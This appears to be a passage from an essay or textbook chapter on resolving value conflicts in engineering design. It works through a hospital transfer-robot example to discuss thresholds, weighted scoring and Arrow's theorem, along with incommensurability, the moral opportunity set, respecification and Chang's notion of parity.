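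Nussbaum accepts part of this. She holds that the ten human capabilities are incommensurable, so more of one can't make up for a shortfall in another. When a government can't secure all of them, "it becomes a purely practical question what to do next." That gives little guidance to a designer who has to answer the question on a deadline.

Context removes some of the conflict. In *designing robots with care* (University of Twente, 2012), van Wynsberghe says that nobody can simply call a robot suited or unsuited to care, because so much depends on the patient and the setting. The conflict between attentiveness and speed, for example, may disappear on a ward where most patients are unconscious during transfers, or where nurses do nearly all the lifting outside visiting hours. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* similarly argues that understanding a care activity helps determine what the robot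 should be able to do. If the valuable part of a lift is the conversation beforehand, the robot can move quickly once the conversation is over.

Minimum levels can rule out more options. Jacobs takes up van de Poel's proposal to set a threshold for every relevant human capability and look for a design that meets them all. Suppose the hospital system sets a maximum wait of 30 minutes for a patient who wants to leave her bed, and a maximum yearly injury risk of 1 in 10,000 from any robot for the average bystander. Suppose also that the longest waits would be 40 minutes with Slow, 25 with Medium and 15 with Fast. Slow is then ruled out by its wait, and Fast by its injury risk of 1 in 5,000. Medium meets both thresholds, so the hospital system can choose it without deciding how many back injuries a collision injury is worth.

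But the answer depends on the thresholds. If patients should wait no more than 20 minutes, only Fast is quick enough, and it is too dangerous. Jacobs would then have the engineers look for a new design before anyone gave up a human capability. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* gives the example of a therapy chatbot whose users need confidential conversations but may also need a professional to notice a crisis. Encryption would protect confidentiality, while monitoring would help a professional notice a crisis. A panic button on an encrypted chatbot would largely provide both, although it relies on a person in crisis to press it. The robot's engineers could similarly try running it at full speed inside closed rooms and slowly in corridors.

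If no such design works, the hospital system has to relax one of the thresholds, and its choice will show how it weighs patients' freedom against bystanders' safety. A threshold also can't rank the designs that pass it. Slow and Medium would both pass a 45-minute limit, and the hospital system would again have to compare 30 back injuries with 4 collision injuries. Some philosophers would say that the two robots might be on a par, but the hospital system would still have to buy one.

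## Can conflicting values be combined in one score?

Engineers choosing between several designs often make a table. They list what they want from the design, score each option on every item, multiply the scores by weights, and pick the option with the highest total. The method is quick, anyone can check the arithmetic, and it always produces a ranking, even when the values conflict.

The scores have to be on comparable scales before anyone can add them. A common approach gives the best option on each value a 1 and the worst a 0, and places the others proportionally in between. In the transfer-robot case, Slow causes 18 fewer collision injuries a year than Fast, and Medium causes 14 fewer, so Medium scores 14/18, or 0.78, on safety. Suppose the hospital system cares slightly more about safety than about preventing back injuries, and sets the weights at 0.55 and 0.45.

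| Design | Safety (weight 0.55) | Back injuries prevented (weight 0.45) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Fast | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

Medium wins. Now suppose the manufacturer withdraws Fast, which came last, before the hospital system places its order. Of the two remaining robots, Slow is the best on safety and the worst on back injuries, and Medium is the reverse, so Slow scores 0.55 and Medium 0.45. Slow now wins, although the two robots and the weights are unchanged and withdrawing the last-placed robot ought to make no difference.

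### Why the order reversed

With three robots on the list, the 0.55 for safety is spread over a range of 18 collision injuries, and the 0.45 over a range of 60 back injuries, so one collision injury counts as much as about 4.1 back injuries. Without Fast, the ranges shrink to 4 collision injuries and 30 back injuries, and one collision injury counts as much as about 9.2 back injuries. Slow and Medium tie when one collision injury counts as much as 7.5 back injuries, so withdrawing Fast reversed their ranking. The hospital system's weight set the importance of the gap between the safest and the most dangerous robot on the list, not the importance of safety itself, as the hospital system had thought. That gap depends on which other robots are for sale.

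A manufacturer that wanted to sell Fast could take advantage of this by adding a more dangerous robot to the comparison. Suppose it adds a fourth robot that prevents 125 back injuries a year and causes 100 collision injuries. Nobody would buy this robot, but it stretches the safety scale so far that the other three all look fairly safe. Fast now scores 0.86, Medium 0.74 and Slow 0.55.

The hospital system could easily repair the arithmetic by setting how many back injuries one collision injury counts for and recalculating the weights whenever the list changes. If it kept that number at 4.1, withdrawing Fast would change the weights to about 0.35 for safety and 0.65 for back injuries, and Medium would still win. But it would need a reason for using 4.1, which so far has come only from two round numbers and a product list.

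### Arrow's theorem

A designer who can't defend a number like 4.1 might look for a rule that works from rankings alone. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can meet a few modest conditions. Arrow was studying how a society could combine its members' preferences. The problem goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that majority voting can go round in a circle. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, gives an engineering example in which designs of increasing power compete on weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. Three of them rank like this:

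| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | A | B | C |
| Power-to-weight ratio | B | C | A |
| Cost | C | A | B |

Suppose an engineer compares three designs in pairs and prefers whichever is better on more criteria. Design A beats B on weight and cost, B beats C on weight and power-to-weight ratio, and C beats A on power-to-weight ratio and cost. Each design loses to another, so the engineer can't use this rule to choose a best one.

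Arrow considered every rule that takes each person's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and turns these rankings into one for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways, so for three people there are 2,197 combinations.
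- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

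If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that the theorem also applies to a single engineer who compares designs by several criteria. As Gaertner explains, Franssen regards the two problems as having the same structure, since each criterion yields a ranking, as each voter does, and the engineer wants to combine the rankings into one. The theorem's conditions carry over fairly naturally. A design that is better on every value should rank higher overall. If one value settled every comparison, it would have lexical priority, and there would be no value conflict in van de Poel's sense.

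Voters usually count equally, but some criteria matter more than others. Gaertner suggests that an engineer could allow for this by counting an important criterion more than once. In the transfer-robot case, weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would give safety 11 votes and the prevention of back injuries 9. The two criteria rank every pair of robots in opposite orders, so safety would win every comparison by 11 votes to 9, even though the weights were meant to make it only slightly more important.

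Weighted scoring avoids this result because it uses the sizes of the differences as well as the rankings, but it violates independence. Suppose engineers make Fast much safer, so that it causes 7 collision injuries a year instead of 20. Fast is still the least safe of the three robots, so its score stays at 0.45. But the safety scale now covers a smaller range, so Medium's score falls from 0.65 to about 0.34, and Slow replaces Medium as the winner with 0.55. Withdrawing Fast doesn't strictly show a violation, because Arrow's condition concerns a fixed set of options. Arrow himself blurred this point by illustrating the condition with a candidate who dies after the vote.

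Some engineers think this is tolerable. In *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) studied charts on which designers compare options two at a time and count the wins. They showed that these charts give the same results as the Borda count, a voting method that awards points for each place in a ranking and also violates independence. They accept that losing independence is devastating in theory but doubt that it does as much harm in practice. That may be right for a team choosing between door handles when no one is trying to influence the result. It is less reassuring when a supplier draws up the list of options, because the supplier could add or remove options to change the ranking.

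### Does the theorem really apply to values?

Before Franssen, Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering. According to Gaertner, they noted that nearly all engineering requirements take one of three forms: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. If the designs can be arranged along one line so that, on every criterion, they get steadily worse on either side of the best one, majority voting among an odd number of criteria never produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But requirements of these forms don't guarantee that such a line exists, as Gaertner's three designs show. Lower weight, lower cost and a higher power-to-weight ratio are all better, yet no single line suits all three criteria.

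Restricting the possible rankings can still help when the actual rankings fit the restriction. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the same idea to benchmarks. It treats each metric as a voter and finds that a consistent overall ranking becomes possible when the metrics' rankings fall into certain patterns.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying the theorem to moral values. She argued that a moral criterion gives a fixed ranking of the options, unlike a person, who can change her mind about which is better. Given the injury figures, the only possible ranking of the robots by safety is Slow, Medium, Fast, so there seems to be no reason to require a rule that also handles the opposite ranking.

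The reply to Hurley's objection is that designers often have to choose their rule before they know the figures. Until the crash tests are over, they may not know which of two arms is safer. Arrow defended unrestricted domain in much the same way, arguing that people choose a procedure before they learn what everyone prefers. But the objection still limits what the theorem shows. The theorem rules out an all-purpose method that works from rankings alone, but it doesn't show that the conflict between nurses and bystanders has no right answer.

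### Three kinds of measurement that avoid the theorem

A ranking records that Slow is safer than Medium, but not how much safer, or whether the difference matters more than 30 back injuries. Arrow left out such information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. With richer information, a designer can satisfy versions of all the other conditions. Any of three kinds will do:

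- Ratio scales, on which zero means none of the value and it makes sense to call one amount twice another. The scores also have to be positive.
- A common unit, so that the designer can compare a gain in one value with a loss in another.
- A common ordering of levels, so that the designer can judge whether one robot's safety is better or worse than another robot's performance on a different value.

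Measuring each value precisely on its own scale isn't enough to combine them in one score. Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when the strength of each person's preferences can be measured but not compared with other people's. By analogy, an engineer might know that one robot's comfort is three times as far above a baseline as another's, and still not know how much safety that comfort is worth.

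With ratio scales, a designer can multiply scores instead of adding them. Changing the units then doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every robot's score by the same amount. Suppose the hospital system measures safety by the average number of days between collision injuries, and multiplies this by the number of back injuries prevented. Slow comes first, with twice Medium's score and five times Fast's. But this score amounts to the ratio of back injuries prevented to collision injuries caused, so it would favour a far slower robot that prevented only 3 back injuries a year. If the hospital system instead measured safety by the number of bystanders unhurt during the year, the figures would be about 99,998 for Slow, 99,994 for Medium and 99,980 for Fast. These are so close that Fast would come first because it prevents the most back injuries.

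Days and people both have true zeros, so both measures are ratio scales, but they can't both be ratio scales of how good a given level of safety is. To choose between them, the hospital system would need to know when one level of safety is twice as good as another. That is clear for length, because two equal rods laid end to end are twice as long as one. It is hard to think of a similar operation for safety or dignity.

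### Trading one value directly for another

To use a common unit, the designer only needs to know how much of one value makes up for a given loss of another, not what zero safety would be. For example, w directly compares the two kinds of injury by giving the number of back injuries that one collision injury counts for. Money can also serve as the common unit, but it isn't necessary. Slow's net benefit is 60 − 2w and Medium's is 90 − 6w. Neither depends on Fast, so no change to Fast can reverse their order.

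The rate needn't be the same at every level. An extra ten minutes' wait is a minor nuisance to a patient who has just rung for help but may be miserable for one who has already waited an hour, so a designer should probably give more weight to shortening long waits. But when injuries fall on different people, the twentieth bystander a robot knocks down is hurt as badly as the first, which is a good reason to keep w constant unless the later victims are frailer or the total starts to frighten people away.

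### When the weakest value decides

A designer who can't state a rate of exchange between two values may still be able to judge whether a design does better on one than on the other. Suppose a panel grades each robot on each value as excellent, good, fair, poor or terrible. Slow gets excellent for bystanders' safety and poor for protecting nurses, Medium gets good and fair, and Fast gets terrible and excellent. The maximin rule selects the option whose lowest grade is highest. The lowest grades are poor for Slow, fair for Medium and terrible for Fast, so it selects Medium. Rawls's reasoning about the worst position has the same form, but it compares the positions of people rather than a design's grades on different values.

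The rule needs no numbers, but the panel must mean the same thing by "poor" for both values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people may have very different standards for awarding grades, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies again. If a nurse calls any preventable back injury terrible and an engineer uses the word only for deaths, they could fill in a table with grades that can't be meaningfully compared.

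Maximin can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose engineers redesign Medium so that it causes 1 collision injury a year instead of 6, but prevents 89 back injuries instead of 90. Protecting nurses is still its weaker value, so if the panel distinguishes 89 from 90, maximin ranks the original robot higher. Five more bystanders a year are then injured to save one nurse from a back injury. Broad grades would hide the problem here, because both robots would be rated fair for nurses, but it would return if a redesign fell just below the boundary between two grades. Maximin suits cases where a very bad result on any one value would ruin the design, such as a lift with excellent brakes and a battery that dies in the middle of a transfer.

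### Do moral values have a common measure?

The two kinds of injury in the transfer-robot case are unusually easy to compare. Both cause pain and can end a career or someone's independence, and a doctor who has treated both could help judge which is worse. A rough common unit therefore seems possible. It is much harder to say how many prevented falls would justify filming patients in the bathroom. Even then, people can often compare how well or badly a design does on each value. For example, they might judge that a live video feed to a public office would be a worse failure of privacy than a slightly slow fall alarm would be of safety.

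Two values might lack a common unit and still allow a true ranking in each case. Greek mathematicians called the side and diagonal of a square incommensurable because no unit fits a whole number of times into both, yet the diagonal is longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* attributes a view of this kind to David Wiggins, for whom two values may be incommensurable because no general rate of exchange between them holds in every situation. That would fit the nursing-home study, in which people's ranking of autonomy and safety changed with the situation. If Wiggins is right, no single weight for autonomy is correct in every situation, but a designer may still be able to judge each case correctly.

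The philosopher Joseph Raz uses the word in a stronger sense, calling two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. His example is a person who could have an equally successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, adding a little pay to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to.

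Suppose a hospital manager has studied the injury figures and can't say that either robot, Slow or Medium, is better. She then learns that Medium will prevent 91 back injuries a year instead of 90. If the robots had been exactly equal, this would make Medium better, but she will probably feel as unsure as before. One explanation is that the robots are incommensurable. Another, which Donald Regan favours, is that one robot is better or they are exactly equal, and she is unsure because the judgement is complicated. Regan's explanation is very plausible here, because she doesn't yet know how badly the collisions will hurt people. It is less plausible if she knows all the facts and the options still seem too different to weigh against each other.

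In *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values*, Boot (2020) bases a larger argument on small improvements like this one. A policy may be better than a fairer one if it greatly increases welfare, and worse if it barely does. Neither policy is better across a wide range between these extremes, and a significant increase in welfare within that range doesn't change this. So no amount of extra welfare exactly balances the loss of fairness. Boot concludes that reason doesn't determine the relative weights, that reasonable people will choose quite different ones, and that any compromise will be partly arbitrary.

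Boot also criticises the idea of splitting the difference. If a seller wants 400 pieces of silver and a buyer offers 300, they can meet at 350. Medium is halfway between Slow and Fast in the back injuries it prevents, but it causes only 6 collision injuries, while the midpoint between Slow's 2 and Fast's 20 is 11. With two scales, a designer has to know how to combine them before finding the middle.

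Boot's conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because people can still judge extreme trade-offs. Hardly anyone would accept a robot that broke a visitor's hip for every back strain it prevented, or reject one that prevented a thousand strains for each bruise. Such judgements put limits on w. If Medium were the best robot for every w within those limits, the lack of an exact rate wouldn't matter, but if the limits were 1 and 10, any of the three robots could be justified.

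### Exchanges that damage what they trade

Raz gives a separate reason why some values are hard to exchange for others. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this is because refusing to put a price on companionship is part of being capable of it. A person who treats it as exchangeable has chosen a different kind of life, which may be fulfilling in other ways. He doesn't attribute the indignation to companionship being worth more than the money, because that would mean anyone who took the money was acting against reason, which he denies.

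Ruth Chang objects that Raz's argument makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. That may matter less for a hospital, whose staff have already joined such a convention. Suppose a manufacturer offered a discount on its robots in return for permission to sell film of patients being lifted. The hospital would damage its patients' trust just by starting to haggle over the price. Raz's argument fits this case well, but it doesn't extend to everything a hospital protects. A hospital that declines to buy a £400,000 sensor hasn't betrayed anyone merely by considering the cost, since it has other patients to treat. Nor does it betray anyone by comparing injuries to nurses with injuries to visitors, since it owes both groups protection.

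Psychologists use the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade, especially for money. In experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas (2001) asked people to choose between commodities, currencies and "noncommodities", such as friendship or freedom from pain. Participants tended to choose noncommodities, and they found choices between noncommodities and currencies the easiest. Beattie and Barlas took this ease as a sign that people were following a rule instead of calculating.

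A rule against selling health for money might help a manager decide about the sensor, though she would still need to know where the money would otherwise go. It doesn't help her choose between Slow and Medium, because health is at stake on both sides. A refusal to trade also doesn't show that the trade would be wrong. It might reflect a real obligation, such as a minimum of privacy that the hospital owes every patient, or a dislike of thinking about the question, and the experiments can't show which.

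### Rates that people reveal by choosing

Many economists and some psychologists would say that the problem is easier than this discussion suggests, because people choose between safety and other things every day, and each choice reveals how much of one they will give up for the other. Boot quotes the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who wrote in 1986 that "tradeoffs are always possible" and that one should choose whatever does the least harm, all things considered. A hospital that buys Medium acts as if w lay between about 2.1 and 7.5, even if every board member says that an injury can't be given a number.

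There is a good argument for finding out such rates and making them consistent. Suppose two hospital systems face the same choice, with the same injury figures, and one buys Slow while the other buys Fast. Together they prevent 180 back injuries a year and cause 22 collision injuries. If both bought Medium, they would prevent just as many back injuries but cause only 12 collision injuries. Ten more people a year are hurt because the two systems used different rates. Someone who thinks the values are incommensurable should still care about those ten, since their injuries could be avoided without any increase in back injuries.

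But this argument supports using the same rate in similar cases, not any particular rate. Two systems would be consistent if they both bought Slow or both bought Fast. The argument also assumes that the cases are alike. If one system mostly treats frail patients, it may have good reason to use a higher rate, and the extra injuries overall may be less serious.

The trade-off rate that a choice reveals may not express a judgement. The clarinettist who becomes a lawyer because she has to choose some career hasn't discovered that law is better. Similarly, the Tiago robot's software had weights because it needed some numbers to run, but nobody had discussed them. Even a careful choice can rest on a mistake, for instance about how often collisions break bones.

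Past choices are therefore better evidence when the people who made them knew the facts, thought about them and bore the consequences themselves. A nurse who regularly lifts patients by hand to spare them a wait shows something about how she weighs the risk to her own back, though she may be under pressure from her manager. Her choice is much weaker evidence of how a hospital should weigh the risk to a visitor's hip. And a hospital system can't defend buying Medium by citing the rate that purchase implies, because it could have defended buying Slow or Fast the same way.

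## How can a designer choose when no single score is justified?

"Put safety first" is probably the advice a robot designer hears most often, and it can mean two very different things, though it seems to make a score unnecessary. One is that safety has lexical priority, so any gain in safety outweighs any loss of capability. A designer who followed that rule would have to keep slowing the robot down until it barely moved. Running Slow at 99 per cent of its speed would presumably prevent a few hundredths of a collision injury a year, and no number of injured nurses could outweigh that. Speed would matter only between equally safe designs, which are rare when engineers measure safety finely.

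Ties are common when safety is measured coarsely. If "safe" means that nobody got hurt in a 100-hour trial, dozens of designs might tie, and the designer could then pick the fastest. Safety then works as a threshold, above which speed can count for more than further safety.

### A wheelchair that takes back control

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) includes a proposal for care robots by Adam Poulsen of Charles Sturt University in Australia. Poulsen wants engineers to make the robot physically safe first. They can then let it make some ethical decisions as it works, so that it can adapt its care to each person's values. If those decisions conflict with safety, safety always takes priority. Poulsen's example is a self-driving wheelchair with sensors that stop it when something is close. An impatient user may take over the steering and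 speed, because independence matters too. But if the user is about to hit someone, the wheelchair locks the controls and drives itself again.

Poulsen's rule is really a threshold, although it sounds like lexical priority, because the sensors take over only within a set distance of an obstacle. Suppose the wheelchair brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. At a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, it needs 0.75 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. Sensors that trigger at that distance would leave the user considerable freedom, while sensors that trigger at 3 metres would take over in almost any busy corridor. The rule doesn't determine the distance, so the designer still has to decide how much independence a lower risk of collision is worth.

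Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, developed a related framework in which a robot ranks the values of care for each person as it works. Poulsen reports that a study with 102 participants found such a robot acceptable and usable. Participants were willing to trust only those decisions by the robot's software that they knew about. This favours a fixed safety rule, since a hospital can explain it to everyone in advance, but it doesn't show how strict the rule should be.

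Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two other contributors to the 2019 article, point out that ethics involves more than preventing harm. They imagine a robot that is looking after a young child and pushes him over to stop him from running in front of a car. If the robot had to follow a rule never to hurt anyone, it would have to let the car hit him. A transfer robot might likewise have to bruise a falling patient's arm to catch her. The designer could widen the rule to cover every harm the robot might prevent, but the robot would then have to weigh a bruise against a fall, which a simple override couldn't do.

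### The moral opportunity set

Van de Poel proposes that the designer first rule out every design that breaches a moral obligation, then look for new designs, and finally choose among those that remain. The first step is a form of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. It needs no common scale, because the designer checks each value only against its own minimum threshold. It also avoids Arrow's theorem, but only by giving up the full ranking that the theorem is about.

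Van de Poel and colleagues use the term "moral opportunity set" for the designs that engineers can build and that meet every minimum. If we again assume that nurses would suffer 200 back injuries a year without robots, the risks that remain under each option are as follows.

| Option | Each nurse's yearly risk of a back injury | Each bystander's yearly risk of a collision injury |
|---|---|---|
| No robots | 20 in 1,000 | 0 |
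| Slow | 14 in 1,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Medium | 11 in 1,000 | 6 in 100,000 |
| Fast | 8 in 1,000 | 20 in 100,000 |

Suppose the hospital system has a duty to keep each bystander's yearly injury risk to no more than 1 in 10,000, and each nurse's to no more than 15 in 1,000. Fast exceeds the first limit, since its risk to bystanders is 1 in 5,000, and having no robots exceeds the second. Slow and Medium meet both limits, so they make up the moral opportunity set. If the nurses' limit were 10 in 1,000 instead, only Fast would meet it, and Fast would still be too dangerous for bystanders. The set would be empty, and the hospital system would face a moral dilemma and have to ask whether to introduce the robots at all.

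Moving either limit can change the result, as with the limits on waiting times. Van de Poel therefore wants such limits to come from outside the decision, for example from the law, technical codes or moral obligations. He recommends using only clear and uncontroversial obligations in the first step, because that step is meant to remove plainly unacceptable designs.

HSE combines limits and trade-offs in much the same way. It bases its upper limit on equity, starting from the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. It objects to relying only on a comparison of costs and benefits because nothing would then cap the risk to any one person. But a hospital can't simply adopt HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, because that figure is for deaths, not injuries, and comes from the activities whose risks are hardest to control. The same limit for injuries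 is far stricter, and the hospital would need its own argument for it, perhaps based on the injuries that trolleys and wet floors already cause.

### A small breach and a large benefit

Suppose the manufacturer develops a fourth robot that can also pick up patients who have fallen. It would prevent 150 back injuries a year and cause 11 collision injuries, so each bystander's yearly risk would be 11 in 100,000, just over the limit of 10 in 100,000. If we add up the injuries, the new robot is better than Medium whenever a collision injury counts as fewer than 12 back injuries, and better than Slow whenever it counts as fewer than 10. But the threshold rules the new robot out no matter how many back injuries it prevents. Van de Poel accepts that satisficing can give advice that seems irrational in cases like this.

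One reply is that a small breach can usually be corrected with little loss of benefit. If both kinds of injury are proportional to the number of lifts, the hospital system could use the new robot about 9 per cent less. It would then cause 10 collision injuries and still prevent about 136 back injuries, far more than Medium. To correct Fast's breach in the same way, the hospital system would have to halve its use. Fast would then prevent only 60 back injuries, as many as Slow, while causing five times as many collision injuries.

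Defenders of the limit can also argue that it protects nobody if it gives way whenever someone offers a good reason. If 11 injuries are acceptable this year, a manufacturer will ask for 12 next year, and the manufacturer will usually supply the estimate of the benefits too. This is a good reason to stop manufacturers from granting their own exceptions, but a weaker reason to ban all exceptions.

In the objector's favour, nobody could detect such a small breach in practice. With about 10 collision injuries a year, chance alone would often move the total up or down by 3. By the rough rule used for cars, distinguishing 11 injuries a year from 10 would take about 400 injuries, or 40 years of data. It seems a mistake to reject a much better robot because one uncertain estimate is slightly higher than another.

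Regulators allow exceptions to their risk limits when there is no better alternative, not because the expected benefit is large. HSE lets an activity continue above its limits only for exceptional reasons. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain, uses the same framework. Under ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), the operator of a plant whose risk is unacceptably high must show that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. ONR also looks for a clear plan to reduce it later. For example, shutting down some stores of hazardous material does not make them any safer. A hospital buying new robots would be unlikely to qualify for an exception, because it can choose not to use them.

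But refusing an exception would be very hard to defend if the benefit were large enough. If the fourth robot would save several nurses' lives a year, few people who believe in a right to protection would insist on the limit to prevent one more collision injury. Those who allowed the exception would then have to say how large a benefit justifies a breach. That threshold is a weight, though they would seldom have to use it.

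### Widening the options

Van de Poel recommends innovation even when some designs already pass, because a better one may be possible. His example is the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal estuary that the Dutch government planned to close off with a dam after the flood of 1953. The dam would have protected people from floods but stopped the tides on which wildlife and fishing depended. Opponents wanted higher dykes, which would have kept the tides but probably protected people less well. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would close only when a storm threatened, and the government eventually built one.

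The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* argues that because conflicts between values depend on how people currently do things, redesigning a practice and its technology may remove the conflict. A hospital could avoid some lifts, for example, by bringing a portable X-ray machine to the bed instead of transferring the patient. This would protect both nurses' backs and visitors' hips.

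The title's claim is too optimistic if it means that redesign can always remove the conflict. The storm barrier eased the conflict between safety and ecology, but it offered less protection than a dam. Similarly, with variable-stiffness joints, the designer still had to choose a speed. Innovation can also create new problems, such as a barrier that fails to close.

### Changing what a value requires

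Sometimes the conflict comes from how a designer has translated a value into a technical requirement. Van de Poel calls changing that translation "respecification", and his best example is about refrigerators.

When governments banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they damage the ozone layer, manufacturers had to replace CFC 12, the coolant in household refrigerators. They wanted a coolant that was safe, healthy and good for the environment, which they took to mean that it didn't burn, wasn't poisonous and broke down quickly in the atmosphere. These requirements conflicted because adding hydrogen atoms to the molecule shortens its life in the atmosphere but makes it more flammable.

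In 1987 two engineers, McLinden and Didion, drew a chart of the possible molecules and left blank the region they considered acceptable on all three criteria, in effect setting a threshold for each. Among the main candidates, only the coolant HFC 134a met all three thresholds, and the industry preferred it. Environmental groups objected that the environmental threshold was too lenient, because HFC 134a warms the climate much more than flammable coolants do. Greenpeace then persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant, and a German certification body approved the refrigerator as safe. Other European manufacturers followed, using propane and isobutane.

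The manufacturers had started judging safety by how likely the refrigerator was to explode, rather than by whether the coolant could burn. This was a better account of safety because people want to avoid an explosion in the kitchen and don't otherwise care what is in the pipes. A refrigerator with a flammable coolant can still have a very low risk of exploding.

A hospital that had specified safety as a maximum arm speed could make a similar change. Speed matters to bystanders mainly because a faster arm hits them harder, so the hospital could set a maximum force instead. In the simple collision model, padding that halves the contact stiffness would then give nurses an arm that moves about 41 per cent faster without hitting visitors any harder.

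Respecification can also lower a standard. If the manufacturer redefined a collision injury as one that needs surgery, Fast might meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, but it would hurt as many people as before. For this reason, Van de Poel's biofuel example is less convincing than the refrigerator one. The original requirement was that fuel crops should not compete with food production, and the new one was that they should compete as little as possible. The new requirement helps a designer choose among fuels, but it allows some of the harm that the original was meant to prevent. A designer can fairly test a new requirement by asking whether a design that meets it still gives people what made the value important to them.

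### When neither robot is better

If no new design is found, the hospital system still has to choose between Slow and Medium. Van de Poel generally favours trading one value directly for another at this stage, because trade-offs are easier to accept among designs that meet every obligation. The choice then depends again on whether one collision injury should count as more or less than 7.5 back injuries, the break-even figure. Even after careful crash tests, a hospital board might not be confident of either answer.

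Ruth Chang thinks that in some hard choices the options are on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) supports this with the small-improvement argument, which lay behind the earlier example of the manager who learns that Medium will prevent 91 back injuries instead of 90. If we call the improved robot Medium Plus, the argument runs as follows:

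1. Neither Slow nor Medium is better than the other.
2. Medium Plus is better than Medium.
3. Medium Plus is not better than Slow.
4. If Slow and Medium were equally good, anything better than Medium would also be better than Slow.
5. So Slow and Medium are not equally good.

Donald Regan would reply, as before, that the board doesn't know which robot is better. Chang answers this kind of reply with a choice of desserts. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds that neither tastes better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. Since the question is only how the desserts taste to this person, they have nothing left to find out. This works well for desserts because the taster is the authority on how they taste, but a board has no such authority over how bad a visitor's broken hip is. It should find out as much as it can about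 the injuries before concluding that neither robot is better.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the robots are comparable. Chang defends that claim elsewhere with a "chaining argument". Suppose a poor version of Medium prevented only 10 back injuries a year and still caused 6 collision injuries. It would clearly be worse than Slow, so the two would be comparable. Suppose it were then improved to prevent one more back injury at a time, until it prevented 90 as Medium does. One back injury seems too small a change to turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Medium must be comparable with Slow too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would imply that adding sand can't make a heap, because one more grain never seems to turn something into a heap, even though enough grains do.

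Chang thinks options can be on a par when they are very different in kind but roughly as good overall. Two essays might both deserve a B, one because it is original but poorly developed and the other because it is solid but unoriginal. Slow and Medium are less different than the two essays, since both robots prevent some injuries and cause others. The main difference in kind is that the robot causes the visitors' injuries but only fails to prevent the nurses'. Someone who thinks this difference matters a great deal, but can't say how much, has the best case for calling the two robots on a par.

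### Creating a reason by committing to it

Chang thinks people can still choose rationally when the facts leave their options on a par. Someone deciding between careers in philosophy and law can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy or the financial security of law, and the commitment gives them a new reason to choose that career. Commitment can't override the facts, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it. People can also "drift" by taking the easiest option without committing to it. Chang considers this rational too, and suspects that many law students chose law this way.

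In *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, Atay Kozlovski applies this to technology. Suppose a committee has to choose between two nuclear reactors, one more secure and the other more sustainable, and decides that they are on a par. It can commit to a green identity, which gives it a reason to build the more sustainable one. Kozlovski adds that if both designs are acceptable, neither choice would be wrong, and a stakeholder survey can show what the group is prepared to commit to.

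Commitments of this kind can leave a hospital with a worse robot than it started with. Suppose the hospital owns Medium Plus and exchanges it for Slow, which is on a par with it. A new board then commits to protecting nurses and exchanges Slow for Medium, which is also on a par with Slow. Each exchange was permissible, but Medium prevents one fewer back injury than Medium Plus and is no better in any other way. Chang allows people to drop a commitment at any moment, and distinguishes commitments from "resolute" choices, which take account of past decisions and bind people in future. To avoid this outcome, the hospital would need a resolute policy as well as a commitment.

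### Is "better" just vague?

Some philosophers, including John Broome, think that hard choices of this kind don't require a fourth relation beyond "better", "worse" and "equally good". They argue that "better" is vague, as "tall" is. A man of middling height may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and an extra millimetre won't make him clearly tall.

This explains the comparisons between the robots. Suppose that a collision injury could reasonably count for anywhere from 5 to 10 back injuries, and that no single figure in that range is the correct one. Medium is better than Slow if the figure is below 7.5, and Medium Plus is better than Slow if it is below 7.75. Both break-even values are well within the range, so it is indeterminate whether Medium is better than Slow, and likewise for Medium Plus. But Medium Plus is better than Medium whatever the figure is. The small improvement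 therefore has the effect that Chang describes, without any need for parity.

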